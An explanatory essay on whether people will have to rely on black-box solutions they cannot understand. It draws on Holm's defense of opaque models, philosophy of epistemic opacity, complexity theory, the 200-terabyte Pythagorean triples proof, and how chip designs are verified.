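# Will People Have to Rely on Black-Box Solutions They Cannot Understand?

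## The claim, its origin and the terms

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without being able to follow how it gets from one to the other. The phrase is older than artificial intelligence, but today people mostly use it for neural networks, programs that learn a task by adjusting huge quantities of numbers until their outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone with access to a network can read these numbers but cannot learn from reading them why the network gave one answer and not another.

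In April 2019 the journalist Edd Gent asked Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, whether people will have to rely on black-box solutions they cannot understand. In her answer, Holm compared such solutions to computer chips, which hold too many circuits for anyone to trace. She expected that some future systems would need the patience of computers and their ability to work in very high-dimensional spaces.

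Space here means the *search space*, the set of all candidate solutions to a problem. It is high-dimensional when many choices vary independently. A manufacturing process with twenty settings and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations, and a person who tried one every second would need about three trillion years to try them all. A computer could not try them all either, but it can try far more than a person can and adjust all twenty settings at once.

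Gent's question involves finding a solution, checking it and understanding it, which do not always occur together. The *solver* is whatever finds the solution, whether a neural network, a search program or a person. The *solution* is what the solver produces, which may be a proof, a circuit, a forecast or a trained model that goes on making decisions. *Verification* means establishing that the solution meets its *specification*, the exact statement of what it must do. *Understanding* is more demanding and means being able to explain why the solution works, in enough detail to predict when it would fail and to adapt it. For example, anyone can verify that a key opens a door, but predicting that the key will jam in a hard frost takes some understanding of the lock.

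### Holm's defense

Holm made her case at more length that same month in "In defense of the black box", published in the journal *Science*. She had informally surveyed her colleagues in the physical sciences and engineering, and a large majority said their main reason for avoiding methods such as deep learning was that they did not know how to interpret the results. Holm took the objection seriously, because an engineer and an AI system may both learn to predict that a bridge will collapse, but only the engineer can explain the prediction with physical models that other people can evaluate. She replied that people routinely accept each other's conclusions without fully knowing where those came from, since so much human judgment rests on experience.

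Holm would use a black box in three cases. The first is where a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one. Advertisers lose almost nothing by showing someone an unwanted ad. In her own field, researchers sort the pixels of microscope images into the different parts of a material, and a network that gets a few pixels wrong still saves graduate students from outlining everything by hand. The second is where a black box gives the best results available, even if its mistakes are serious. Her examples were mammograms and self-driving cars, both of which have since built up track records. She noted that a doctor checks the reading of a mammogram, while a car makes life-or-death decisions before any person can step in. The third is where the results might inspire new research. A network that diagnosed diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina could also tell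 men's retinas from women's. No one had noticed a difference before, and researchers went looking for the reason.

All this assumes an ideal black box and a user who can assess the possible harm and define the best result unambiguously. Holm warned that real systems may be biased, may fail outside the domain of their training, and may be brittle, meaning easy to fool. These faults can compound, because a biased model may do harm that stays hidden. She also conceded that a black box cannot supply causes or understanding, so it cannot explain why a bridge fell.

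Holm's claim in the *Science* article is much weaker than her claim in the interview. In the article, she argued that people *may* use black boxes, and most of her examples have alternatives: students can outline images by hand, doctors can read mammograms and people can drive. The idea that people will have no choice comes from her answer to Gent, and it needs a separate argument.

### The argument in premises

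Holm did not set that argument out formally. A reasonable reconstruction goes like this:

- Premise 1: Some valuable problems have solutions that only a machine can find, because the search is beyond human reach.
- Premise 2: Nobody can reduce the results to something a person can grasp.
- Premise 3: People are nevertheless justified in relying on them.
- Conclusion: People will have to rely on some solutions that they cannot understand.

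Premise 2 could mean either that the particular solution a machine has found resists explanation or that every adequate solution to the problem does. Only the second reading supports the claim that people will have to rely on black boxes. If a search finds an incomprehensible network when a short formula would have worked as well, people who use the network have chosen a black box without being forced to. The claim therefore depends heavily on how often an *interpretable model*, a predictive model simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output, would work as well. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel discusses a test for such models from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, which requires that a person be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time.

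The main counterargument is that premise 3 is false where failure would do serious harm. If nobody can explain a solution, it may be impossible to verify, and then nobody has good grounds for trusting it with something like a bridge. Creel points out that scientists can often verify a computation's result only with another computation, which is one reason to want to know how a computation works.

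Defenders of black boxes can appeal to a *track record*, meaning evidence of reliability from past performance alone. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) uses the example of chess engines, whose moves people trust because the engines win. But chess is a very favorable case because every game ends in a result anyone can check, a loss harms nobody, and the rules stay the same. Other uses carry the risk of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions in which people trained or tested a system and those in which they use it. After a large enough shift, the track record is evidence only of how the system performed under the earlier conditions.

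*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) offers a more careful defense of premise 3. Doboszewski and Elder, philosophers who study how astronomers turn sparse radio data into pictures of black holes, hold that performance can establish a method's reliability even if nobody understands its inner workings, much as people can trust a microscope without knowing the optics. But they say that astronomers should trust machine learning here only where other methods provide independent checks on the results. Where such checks exist, they see little need for explainable models. Some physicists lean the same way. David Sutherland, a theorist whom Claire Malone interviewed for *AI's black box problem*, ranks reproducibility above interpretability. Reproducibility alone can't be enough, since a biased system will reproduce its bias, and Malone adds that researchers must show that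 a model behaves robustly across datasets and conditions.

A second objection to the argument is that premise 2 is perhaps wrong because the box can be at least partly opened. Creel calls it premature and unnecessary to give up on transparency. Stein and Raidl (2026), however, argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that some opacity may be irreducible. The course of a network's training depends sensitively on its random starting values, on feedback from each adjustment to the next, and on the training data. Removing these features would fundamentally change how networks learn. This supports premise 2 less than it might seem to, because the argument is about how a network came to be the way it is. Biologists can explain how a heart pumps blood without a record of the mutations that produced it. Stein and Raidl also distinguish the opacity of learning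 from the opacity of predictions, although they expect progress on one to help with the other.

### Where the opacity sits

People use "black box" for at least three situations, and the argument is much stronger in some of them than in others.

Sometimes the solver is opaque but the solution is readable. US cryptography standards adopted in 2000 include mathematical curves built from "seeds", numbers that the National Security Agency supplied without saying where they came from. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that one of its internal Claude models had found their origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary 1990s random number generator, started from a computer's clock. For one of the most widely used curves, the seed was candidate number 1,842 in a run that began on August 16, 1997, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un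 misterio* (2026). How the network inside Claude hit on the idea remains obscure, but this hardly matters, because anyone can start the generator at the right second and compare its output with the seed. All 160 bits match, and the researchers published their code, as News.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports. The comparison is a *checker*, a procedure that accepts or rejects a solution and is simpler and better trusted than the solver.

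In other cases the solution is too large to read. The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by using a computer to show that each of more than 1,000 configurations has a certain property. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) explains that no person could do this in a reasonable time. It borrows the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's term "surveyable" for a proof that mathematicians can definitively check by hand. No single step of the four-color proof is mysterious, but there are too many steps for a person to check. One remedy is a *formal proof*, which is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. People then have to trust the checker and make sure that the theorem it checked is the one they meant.

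The hardest solution to check is one that is itself a running black box. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have considered using deep learning to decide which particle collisions to keep. According to Creel, the sorting discards all but about 100 of the 600 million collisions that occur each second. The network is itself the solution, and it keeps making decisions about collisions that no one has seen. A specification is also hard to write, because if physicists could define an "interesting" collision exactly, they could program the definition directly. Holm's examples of cars and mammograms are also running black boxes, so the high-stakes part of her defense concerns the kind of solution that is hardest to check.

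### Opaque to whom?

Philosophers call the general condition *epistemic opacity*. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Iñaki San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* explains that learning more can remove ordinary opacity but never all of essential opacity, and that both come in degrees. Premise 2 needs something like the essential kind, which is easy to claim too quickly. For example, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) infers opacity "in principle" partly from the fact that learning systems determine part of their own programs without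 human oversight. But someone might have been able to follow that process even though nobody did.

Beisbart instead objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements are relevant. If the elements of a climate simulation are large chunks, such as the state of the model at each date, there are few enough for a scientist to know something about each, and the simulation isn't opaque. If they are single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems better for neural networks. As Creel notes, someone could trace every artificial neuron's response to a picture, at least in a smaller network, and still not know why the network classified the picture correctly.

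A group can understand something that no single person does. Humphreys contrasts teamwork in science, where researchers divide a proof or procedure among themselves, with simulations so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand the computation. Holm's chips look like teamwork. No one traces all the circuits, but different engineers know different parts and check them against written descriptions of what each must do. The systems she predicted, which search high-dimensional spaces on people's behalf, might have no such team. The comparison therefore makes it plausible that people can live with not understanding something individually, as they already do, but it gives much less support to relying on something that no one understands, even collectively.

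### What transparency is for

Creel gives two reasons for wanting transparency. One is scientific explanation, which on some leading accounts requires knowing the parts of a mechanism and how they interact. The other is catching artifacts, meaning behavior that a system's designers did not expect or want. Google researchers once had an image-recognition network generate pictures of dumbbells, and the pictures included arms. They suspected that the network's training images had never shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel doubts that they would have found this out from the network's successes alone. The network would have done well on photographs from gyms, and the problem would have appeared only with a picture of a dumbbell by itself.

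More broadly, Creel argues that there are three kinds of transparency, and a person can have any one without the others. They may know which algorithm a program carries out, how the code carries it out, or what happened in a particular run with its hardware and data. The dumbbell pictures revealed a quirk of the training data, which was enough to fix that fault, but they didn't make the network's calculations any clearer. But one of Creel's examples shows that people can also catch errors without examining a program's inner workings. Cosmologists implemented the same model with two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors unknown to their field.

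### Having to rely and finding it convenient

Eric Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes opacity as an inability to survey the steps from input to output in time for whoever has to decide. He sets aside how much of this inability comes from physical reality and how much from weighing benefits against drawbacks. Answering Gent's question requires that distinction, because the question is whether people will have to rely on black-box solutions, not just whether they will.

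In black hole imaging, the motive for using machine learning is mostly speed. Astronomers published their famous first image in 2019 from data collected in 2017, but an image from the 2018 data took until 2024. Doboszewski and Elder name this growing backlog as the most important reason for trying machine learning. The existing methods work but are slow, and future telescopes will make the backlog worse. The pressure is greater at the Large Hadron Collider, where the experiments produce far more data than anyone can store. But the new networks there still compete with older, slower sorting methods, and some physicists want to keep the procedures they can check. A black box would be very convenient in both fields, but it would be necessary only if every method people can follow failed, however much time and money they were willing to spend.

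## What mathematics says about solutions too large to understand

If people ever have to use a black box, the most likely reason is that the problem has too many candidate solutions for any other method to work. A problem with *n* yes-or-no choices has 2ⁿ candidates, so each added choice doubles the number. Ten choices give 1,024 candidates, which a person could go through in an afternoon. Thirty give about a billion. A computer that tried a billion candidates per second would need about 37 years for sixty choices and about 40 trillion years for a hundred.

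Search spaces this large are a problem for computers as well as people. A machine a billion times faster than a person can handle only thirty more yes-or-no choices in the same time, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. So raw speed explains little of machines' success in large search spaces, which comes from skipping almost all of the possibilities.

A program can skip candidates by pruning. Suppose it has to color the whole numbers from 1 to *n* red or blue so that no *Pythagorean triple*, three numbers with a² + b² = c², is all one color. The smallest triple is 3, 4, 5. Once the program has made 3 and 4 red, it must make 5 blue, so it skips every coloring in which all three are red. Those colorings are an eighth of all the candidates, however large *n* is.

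Gradients work when the choices are numbers that can vary smoothly, as in a neural network. Calculus gives the slope of the network's error with respect to all its numbers, so a training program can nudge each number in the direction that reduces the error, then repeat. A run of a million steps visits a million points in a space that may have billions of dimensions. It usually finds a good solution, but there may be a better one.

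A program can also train on earlier problems and then guess where to look in a new one. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so nobody finds long proofs by listing them all. Yet the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that in October 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved about a tenth of some 4,000 open mathematical problems, with about three hours of computing on each.

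A huge search space doesn't by itself make the solution opaque, because what the search leaves behind depends on the method. Pruning can leave a record of every case it ruled out, and a learned guess may lead to a proof that people can read, but gradient-based search leaves only a network.

### Finding and checking

Computer scientists describe the gap between finding a solution and checking one with two classes of yes-or-no problems. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems in which every yes answer has a short *certificate*, evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

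The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Anyone given 300 names can check the 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, including whether three colors are enough for a given map, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for all.

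The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose yes answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes the answer is no and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by a person or a machine. Aaronson noted that the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October didn't include a proof of P ≠ NP, "surely not for lack of trying". In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. This leaves P versus NP open because, as Computational Complexity explains, computations restricted to algebra may be much weaker than ordinary ones.

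Another result from that autumn shows how far a theorem about search can be from practice. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on at most three variables. Coloring triples is one such problem, with conditions like "at least one of 3, 4 and 5 is red". The obvious algorithm tries all 2ⁿ assignments. Many researchers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in *n*. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis with algorithms whose running time has an exponent of roughly n log log n / √(log n) instead of *n*.

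Brunner, Demaine and colleagues point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that this exponent is only slightly smaller than *n*. It eventually exceeds n^0.99, and a 1990 hypothesis that rules out exponents as small as n^0.99 remains plausible. There is also no practical gain. In the simplified model of *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), no algorithm of this design beats the older ones on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

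Even an answer to P versus NP might change little in practice. Fortnow observes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers handle the problems people care about. P ≠ NP also wouldn't set computers apart from people, since a problem without a fast algorithm is hard for both. NP matters to Gent's question because an opaque solver does the least harm on NP problems, where anyone can check a yes answer without knowing where it came from.

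That protection doesn't extend to "no" answers. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Checking its length of 855,597 units takes only addition. Proving that no shorter route existed took until May 2004 and used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. But by June 2003, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better one could have saved at most 69. That would have been close enough for a delivery company. A checkable limit on how much better an answer could be is often as useful as a proof that it is the best.

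### A 200-terabyte proof

The coloring problem is an extreme example of the difference between yes and no answers. Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham had asked whether people could color all the whole numbers, with finitely many colors, so that no Pythagorean triple is all one color. Graham offered $100 for the two-color case. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) settled it in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showing that two colors are enough for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

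The result for 7,824 is easy to check because the coloring is just a list of reds and blues, and a computer can test every triple in about a second. The result for 7,825 is a claim about all possible colorings, and there are 2⁷⁸²⁵ of them, a number with 2,356 digits.

Heule and colleagues began by translating the problem into logic. They gave each number a variable that was true for one color and false for the other. They then gave each of the 9,472 triples two conditions, one ruling out all true and one ruling out all false. A 19-line program did this translation. They could then drop any triple containing a number that appears in no other triple, because that number can take whatever color is needed at the end. Repeating this step left 7,336 triples. Because the two colors are interchangeable, the researchers also fixed the color of 2,520, the number that occurs most often, which halved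 the work.

Next, one program split the problem into a million cases by fixing the colors of between 12 and 49 numbers in each, choosing numbers whose colors would force those of many others. It then split each case again, making billions of smaller ones, and a second program refuted these one after another, reusing what it had derived along the way. At one minute per case, a person would need about 1,900 years to get through just one billion of them. The computers needed about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 processor cores. They would have needed about 300,000 hours with the usual settings, but the researchers had hand-tuned the splitting program's constants, which they call "magic". A bad constant could only have wasted time, because the checker would still have rejected a false proof.

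The proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Reading it at 25 characters a second, without sleeping, would take about 250,000 years. Heule and colleagues write that, from a human point of view, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information", but they had a computer check all of it. Later that year, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the check with a program that had itself been formally proved correct. This required a more detailed version of the proof, which filled 389 terabytes, but the checker never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory. The result still depends on the problem having been translated correctly into logic, but the code for the translation is only 19 lines long, so a person can read it. The case therefore strongly supports premise 3, that people can be justified in relying on something they can't understand.

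The result has a partial explanation. In every valid coloring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have the same color, while 625 and 7,800 both have the other color. But 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², so 7,825 can't take either color. Anyone can follow that last step. Computer search established that the four smaller numbers must have those colors, but nobody has explained why in a form a person could understand.

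### The short proof that turned up later

A coloring is its own certificate, but the impossibility result had no known short certificate. Whether "no" answers to NP problems always have short certificates is another open question, and most experts expect that they don't. Even if the experts are right, a particular problem with no known short proof may still have one.

For example, ten pigeons can't fit into nine holes with one pigeon per hole, as a person can see by counting. Many solvers are based on *resolution*, a rule that combines two conditions into a third. If a program can use only resolution, the shortest possible proof grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. The method would therefore produce an enormous proof of something obvious.

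Heule and colleagues asked whether their theorem also has a proof that humans can read, or whether their enormous case-by-case proof is the best possible. They thought it conceivable that only proofs like theirs exist for each number of colors, and that these proofs grow so quickly with the number of colors that the general statement is unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics.

Ten years later, Leng (2026) answered much of the question for two colors. *A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples* gives a short proof that every red-and-blue coloring of the whole numbers contains a single-colored triple. Leng writes red as +1 and blue as −1, multiplies the colors of a triple in pairs and adds the three products. If the triple contains both colors, one pair matches and two don't, so the sum is −1. If no triple had a single color, the average sum over any collection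 of triples would also be −1. But Leng shows that, over a carefully chosen infinite family of triples, each of the three products averages zero or more. Those three averages can't add up to −1, so a single-colored triple must exist.

The solver was ChatGPT Astra. Leng first asked it for a proof covering any number of colors, but after ten hours it had neither proved nor disproved the statement. Leng then asked for a new proof of the two-color case and rewrote the resulting argument in more detail. Wesley independently gave a second theoretical proof the same year, using only linear algebra and counting. Xiao (2026) mentions both proofs in *Pythagorean pairs in boxes of prime powers* and notes that the question is still open for three or more colors.

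The big proof is still needed for the exact figure of 7,825, because Leng's proof implies only that the coloring must fail at some point. That figure may be an accident of arithmetic with no satisfying explanation. Still, a machine found the main reason that coloring is impossible, and people can understand it. In 2016, the theorem had looked like a perfect example for premise 2, the claim that nobody can reduce the results of some machine searches to something a person can understand.

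### Most strings have no short description

Another part of mathematics seems to offer premise 2 more support. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. The programming language makes little difference, because a translator from one language to another adds only a fixed length. A string of a million zeros has a very short program. So do the first million binary digits of π, although they look random. The shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about a million bits long and consists of little more than the string itself.

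Counting shows that the coin tosses are the normal case. A string of *n* bits can be shortened by *k* bits or more only if some program of at most n − k bits prints it. The number of such programs is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k) = 2^(n−k+1) − 1,

and each of them prints at most one string. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. Dividing gives the result that fewer than one string in 2^(k−1) can be shortened by *k* bits or more. For 11 bits this is fewer than one in 1,024, and for 21 bits fewer than one in a million, no matter how long the strings are.

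Inside a computer, every proof and every neural network is a string of bits. That alone doesn't show that almost all of them lack a shorter description and are therefore impossible for people to understand.

The theorem concerns strings picked at random, but nobody picks solutions at random. The coloring of the numbers up to 7,824 takes 7,824 bits to write down, but a program of a few lines can produce one by going through all the colorings in order and printing the first that works. More generally, if a problem has a short specification that a computer can check solutions against, and a solution exists, then some solution has a description barely longer than the specification. A trained network isn't a random string either. Its training program, data and random starting values together describe it completely, although the data may take up more room than the network.

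A further difficulty is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suppose one could. Then a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of more than a billion bits. But this short program would itself be a description of the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, people can show that a string has a short description by producing one, but they can hardly ever prove that no short description exists.

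The 200-terabyte proof, for example, shrank to 14 terabytes with a combination of general-purpose compression tools and techniques designed for proofs of this kind. Heule and colleagues knew how the proof had been produced, so they stored only the list of case splits, which took 68 gigabytes and from which anyone can regenerate the rest. No one could have known from the 14-terabyte file alone that it could be made 200 times smaller. A program had chosen the splits, so in principle the program and its settings would be an even shorter description.

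A short description of a solution doesn't always help people understand it. "Print the first coloring that works" specifies its result exactly but explains nothing about it. Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, provide a more extreme example. The complete rules for one with ten internal states fit on an index card. But Aaronson reports that Jeffrey Ketchersid, with the help of Claude agents, proved that the longest-running of these machines that eventually stop runs for more steps than Graham's number, which is so large that its digits wouldn't fit in the observable universe. For machines with 230 states, the usual axioms of set theory can't even determine this maximum running time. Conversely, a telephone directory is easy to understand even though it has no description much shorter than itself.

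So Kolmogorov complexity is the wrong measure for premise 2. It sets an upper limit on how much anyone can leave out of a full description, but it doesn't determine whether a person could understand what remains.

### How simple can an explanation be?

People often explain a complicated model with a simpler one that gives similar answers. A simpler model that matched the original on every possible input would be a complete description of what the original does, so by definition it can't be shorter than the shortest such description. Any shorter explanation must disagree with the original somewhere. This assumes that an explanation has to reproduce the model's behavior in full. The theorem doesn't establish how often the two disagree or whether those inputs ever occur. One disagreement in a trillion might be irrelevant, or it might be a rare and disastrous failure that ordinary testing would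 miss.

A stronger limit holds even if the explanation may contain errors. A rule that takes thirty yes-or-no symptoms and returns a yes-or-no diagnosis can give either answer for each of the 2³⁰ combinations of symptoms, about a billion. Almost every such rule takes about a billion bits to specify exactly. If the explanation may be wrong on a tenth of the combinations, almost every rule still needs about 570 million bits.

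But this theorem, like the one about strings, assumes a rule picked at random from all possible rules and counts every combination of symptoms equally. Real diseases cause some combinations far more often than others, and a diagnosis may depend mainly on a few symptoms. A rule that uses five of the thirty symptoms needs a table with only 32 entries.

The same thing happens with quantities that vary smoothly, such as the settings of a manufacturing process. If a small change in any setting changes the result only a little, a table can approximate the whole process by dividing each setting's range into, say, ten steps. With twenty settings, the table has 10²⁰ entries, and in the worst case no method of description avoids this kind of exponential growth. If only three settings matter, a thousand entries are enough. An engineer who wants to know only what happens near one combination of settings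 may need just twenty slopes, one for each setting, although these may be badly wrong elsewhere.

These limits also apply to machines. A typical rule for a hundred symptoms would take 2¹⁰⁰ bits, which no computer could store. Every trained model is therefore an exception among all possible models, with far more structure than a random one. Opacity can arise only in the enormous range between what a mind can hold and what a machine can store. For example, a random rule for thirty symptoms would take about 134 megabytes, which a phone could store but no doctor could learn.

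Mathematicians can prove that this range contains rules nobody can simplify, but not that any of them are useful, because that depends on how diseases, materials and markets behave. Some researchers argue that a simple and accurate model often exists where people now use a complicated one. They can test this in each case by looking for a simple model and comparing its results with those of the black box. Finding one that does as well settles the question for that case. If nobody finds one, that is only weak evidence that none exists, though it gets stronger as more people and machines try.

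## How ordinary chips are designed and checked

Nvidia's Rubin processor, announced in January 2026, has 336 billion transistors, the microscopic switches that make up a chip. Looking at one per second would take more than 10,000 years, so Holm was right that nobody traces all the circuits. Whether this makes chips a good model for black boxes depends on how engineers come to trust a design that none of them has fully traced. They build that trust in stages, as the design goes from a written document to a piece of silicon.

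### From document to silicon

Architects start by writing a specification in ordinary language, with tables and diagrams. For a processor, it defines what every instruction must do. People, rather than software, make almost all the decisions at this stage. The architects understand the whole chip in outline, and they check the plan by running typical programs on a rough software model of it. No program can check that the specification describes what customers want.

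Engineers next write code that describes the hardware, in a language such as Verilog. They call this code *RTL*, for register-transfer level, because it defines how values move between registers, small stores of bits, at each tick of the chip's clock. One line might put the sum of two registers into a third. Each block of code belongs to a team that can read and explain it. The teams simulate the code on huge numbers of test cases and compare the results with a reference model. They also use formal tools to prove particular properties, for example that two blocks never write to the same register at once. Verification takes roughly half of a project's time, according to Siemens EDA's industry survey, the *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

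In *logic synthesis*, a program turns the RTL into a *netlist*, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. A gate computes a simple function, such as AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The line of RTL that adds two numbers doesn't specify how to add them. The program may choose a circuit that passes the carry from digit to digit, as people do on paper, or a larger and faster one that works out many carries at once. Engineers set targets for speed, area and power. They understand the program's methods but not each of its millions of choices. A second program checks that the netlist does the same thing as the RTL.

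More software then places all the gates and routes the wires between them through a dozen or more layers of metal. Engineers often arrange the biggest blocks themselves. They can look up any wire, but nobody could say why each one runs where it does. Separate programs again do the final checks. One adds up the delays along the paths through the circuit to check that signals arrive before the next clock tick. Another checks that the shapes obey the factory's rules, such as the minimum gap between wires, and a third reconstructs the circuit from the shapes and compares it with the netlist.

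Engineers call sending the layout to the factory *tapeout*. The factory prints the layout onto silicon by shining light through stencils. Light blurs patterns this small, so software distorts the stencil designs until the simulated result matches the intended shapes. The factory's engineers understand how to make transistors but don't need to know what the chip is for. They measure samples throughout production.

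Engineers test finished chips for manufacturing defects and design errors. A speck of dust can ruin one copy of a good design, so designers add circuitry that lets a test machine load chosen bits into the registers, run the clock and read the result. Software picks the bits by searching for inputs that would expose each likely defect. To find design errors, engineers run real programs on the first chips for weeks.

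### Two circuits that should agree

The check after synthesis matters most for the comparison with black boxes. Suppose a car's warning light must come on when the engine is running (*a*) and either the driver's door (*b*) or the passenger's door (*c*) is open. An engineer writes this as (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*), which takes three gates. The synthesis program replaces it with *a* AND (*b* OR *c*), which takes two.

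To find out whether the circuits are equivalent, a checker feeds the same three inputs to both and joins their outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. Engineers call the combined circuit a *miter*. A solver then looks for an input that makes the miter output 1, using the same kind of logical search that settled the Pythagorean triples problem. If *a* is 0, both circuits output 0. If *a* is 1, both reduce to *b* OR *c*. These two cases cover all eight combinations of inputs, so the miter can never output 1 and the circuits are equivalent.

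Suppose a bug in the synthesis program produced (*a* AND *b*) OR *c* instead. The solver would find the input *a* = 0, *b* = 0, *c* = 1. With the engine off and the passenger's door open, the original circuit leaves the light off and the new one turns it on. Anyone can check this by hand and see the mistake.

Testing every input is practical for a warning light but for few other circuits. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 128 inputs, which gives 2¹²⁸ combinations, far too many to try. A solver that treated a whole chip as a single problem would probably fail too. But most registers in the RTL normally have a counterpart in the netlist, so the checker can pair them up and compare only the logic between them. Within each piece of logic, it looks for intermediate points where the two circuits agree, and each match makes the next one easier to prove.

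The check is quick because the synthesis program leaves points in the new circuit that can be matched to the original. There may be no short proof that two circuits never differ, and a program that rearranged everything freely could make the check impossibly slow. Two multipliers that work in different ways, a notoriously hard case, can defeat a general-purpose solver even at modest sizes. An opaque search can produce something easy to verify, but it helps a great deal if the result stays close to something that people wrote.

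This comparison and the later one between netlist and layout give engineers good reason to believe that a layout nobody has read carries out the logic of the RTL. A wrong gate would get through only if the synthesis program made an error and the checker missed it. But the comparisons show only that the layout matches the RTL, so if the RTL is wrong, the chip will be wrong in the same way.

### Parts that come with an explanation

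Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* (2020) offers a theory of why people trust some engineered things and not others. In design, Flint says, people build a thing out of parts and give each part a "story", a simple and accurate account of what it does. A programmer using a database can think about rows and tables and ignore where the bits are in memory. In search, a program tries many candidates and keeps whichever scores best. Most possible candidates are too complicated to describe simply, and nothing in the process favors the ones that aren't, so the winner usually is too. Flint concludes that people can come to trust it only by testing it from the outside, which is adequate for simple things but not for an aircraft. US regulators approve a new aircraft partly on the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works.

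Flint's main example is a neural network that has learned to sort lists of whole numbers. No matter how many lists it has sorted correctly, there are always longer lists and larger numbers that nobody has tried. Flint would not trust the network with people's lives without taking it apart and understanding it piece by piece.

Chip design fits this theory poorly. Synthesis and placement are searches in Flint's sense, yet engineers trust the results without taking them apart, because a checker confirms that the gates match code that people designed. The sorting network is even simpler to guard against errors, since a few lines of code can check that each output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, and an ordinary sorting program can take over if the check fails. Flint's conclusion is too strong wherever an exact specification exists. It is far more convincing for a network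 that tells cats from dogs, because nobody knows how to write the code to check it against.

In the comments, one reader doubted that designed things are understandable in themselves, since Isaac Newton could not have understood much about a pile of smartphones. A modern engineer has documentation and has seen similar phones before. Flint agreed that people understand a thing together with its documentation. Likewise, without the RTL, even the company that made one of Holm's chips would find it very hard to read.

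Another reader argued that search can produce neat parts, as evolution has. Flint replied that parts are not enough without stories, and that people have studied trees for centuries and still don't fully understand them. The sorting example also drew criticism for assuming that a single wrong output would kill. One reader said the network would be the better choice if the only alternative were a human sorter and the lists were sure to resemble millions that the network had already handled, but that a system that could survive a mistake would be better still. Flint conceded that the example was unrealistic but maintained that some safety properties have to hold at every step, and that outside testing alone can't establish them.

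One commenter asked whether a thing works *because of* the explanation given for it or because it passed an evaluation. An explanation added afterward may be accurate, but it didn't help make the thing work. A chip's explanation does help, because it is the register-transfer level (RTL) code from which one program derives the gates. Another program checks that the gates match the code.

### The Pentium division bug

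In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. A computer with Intel's new Pentium processor gave a different total from his other machines. Nicely spent months ruling out faults in his program and the rest of the computer before he concluded that the chip could not divide properly. Intel's engineers had already found the fault that summer, but the company hadn't told its customers.

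The Pentium divided roughly as people do on paper, working out the quotient one digit at a time. It used a table to choose each digit from the leading bits of the divisor and the remainder. Five of the table's 1,066 entries held 0 when they should have held 2. As a result, about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers gave a wrong answer. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came out as 1.3337 instead of 1.3338. Intel first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed accurate division. After a public outcry, it offered them to everyone and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

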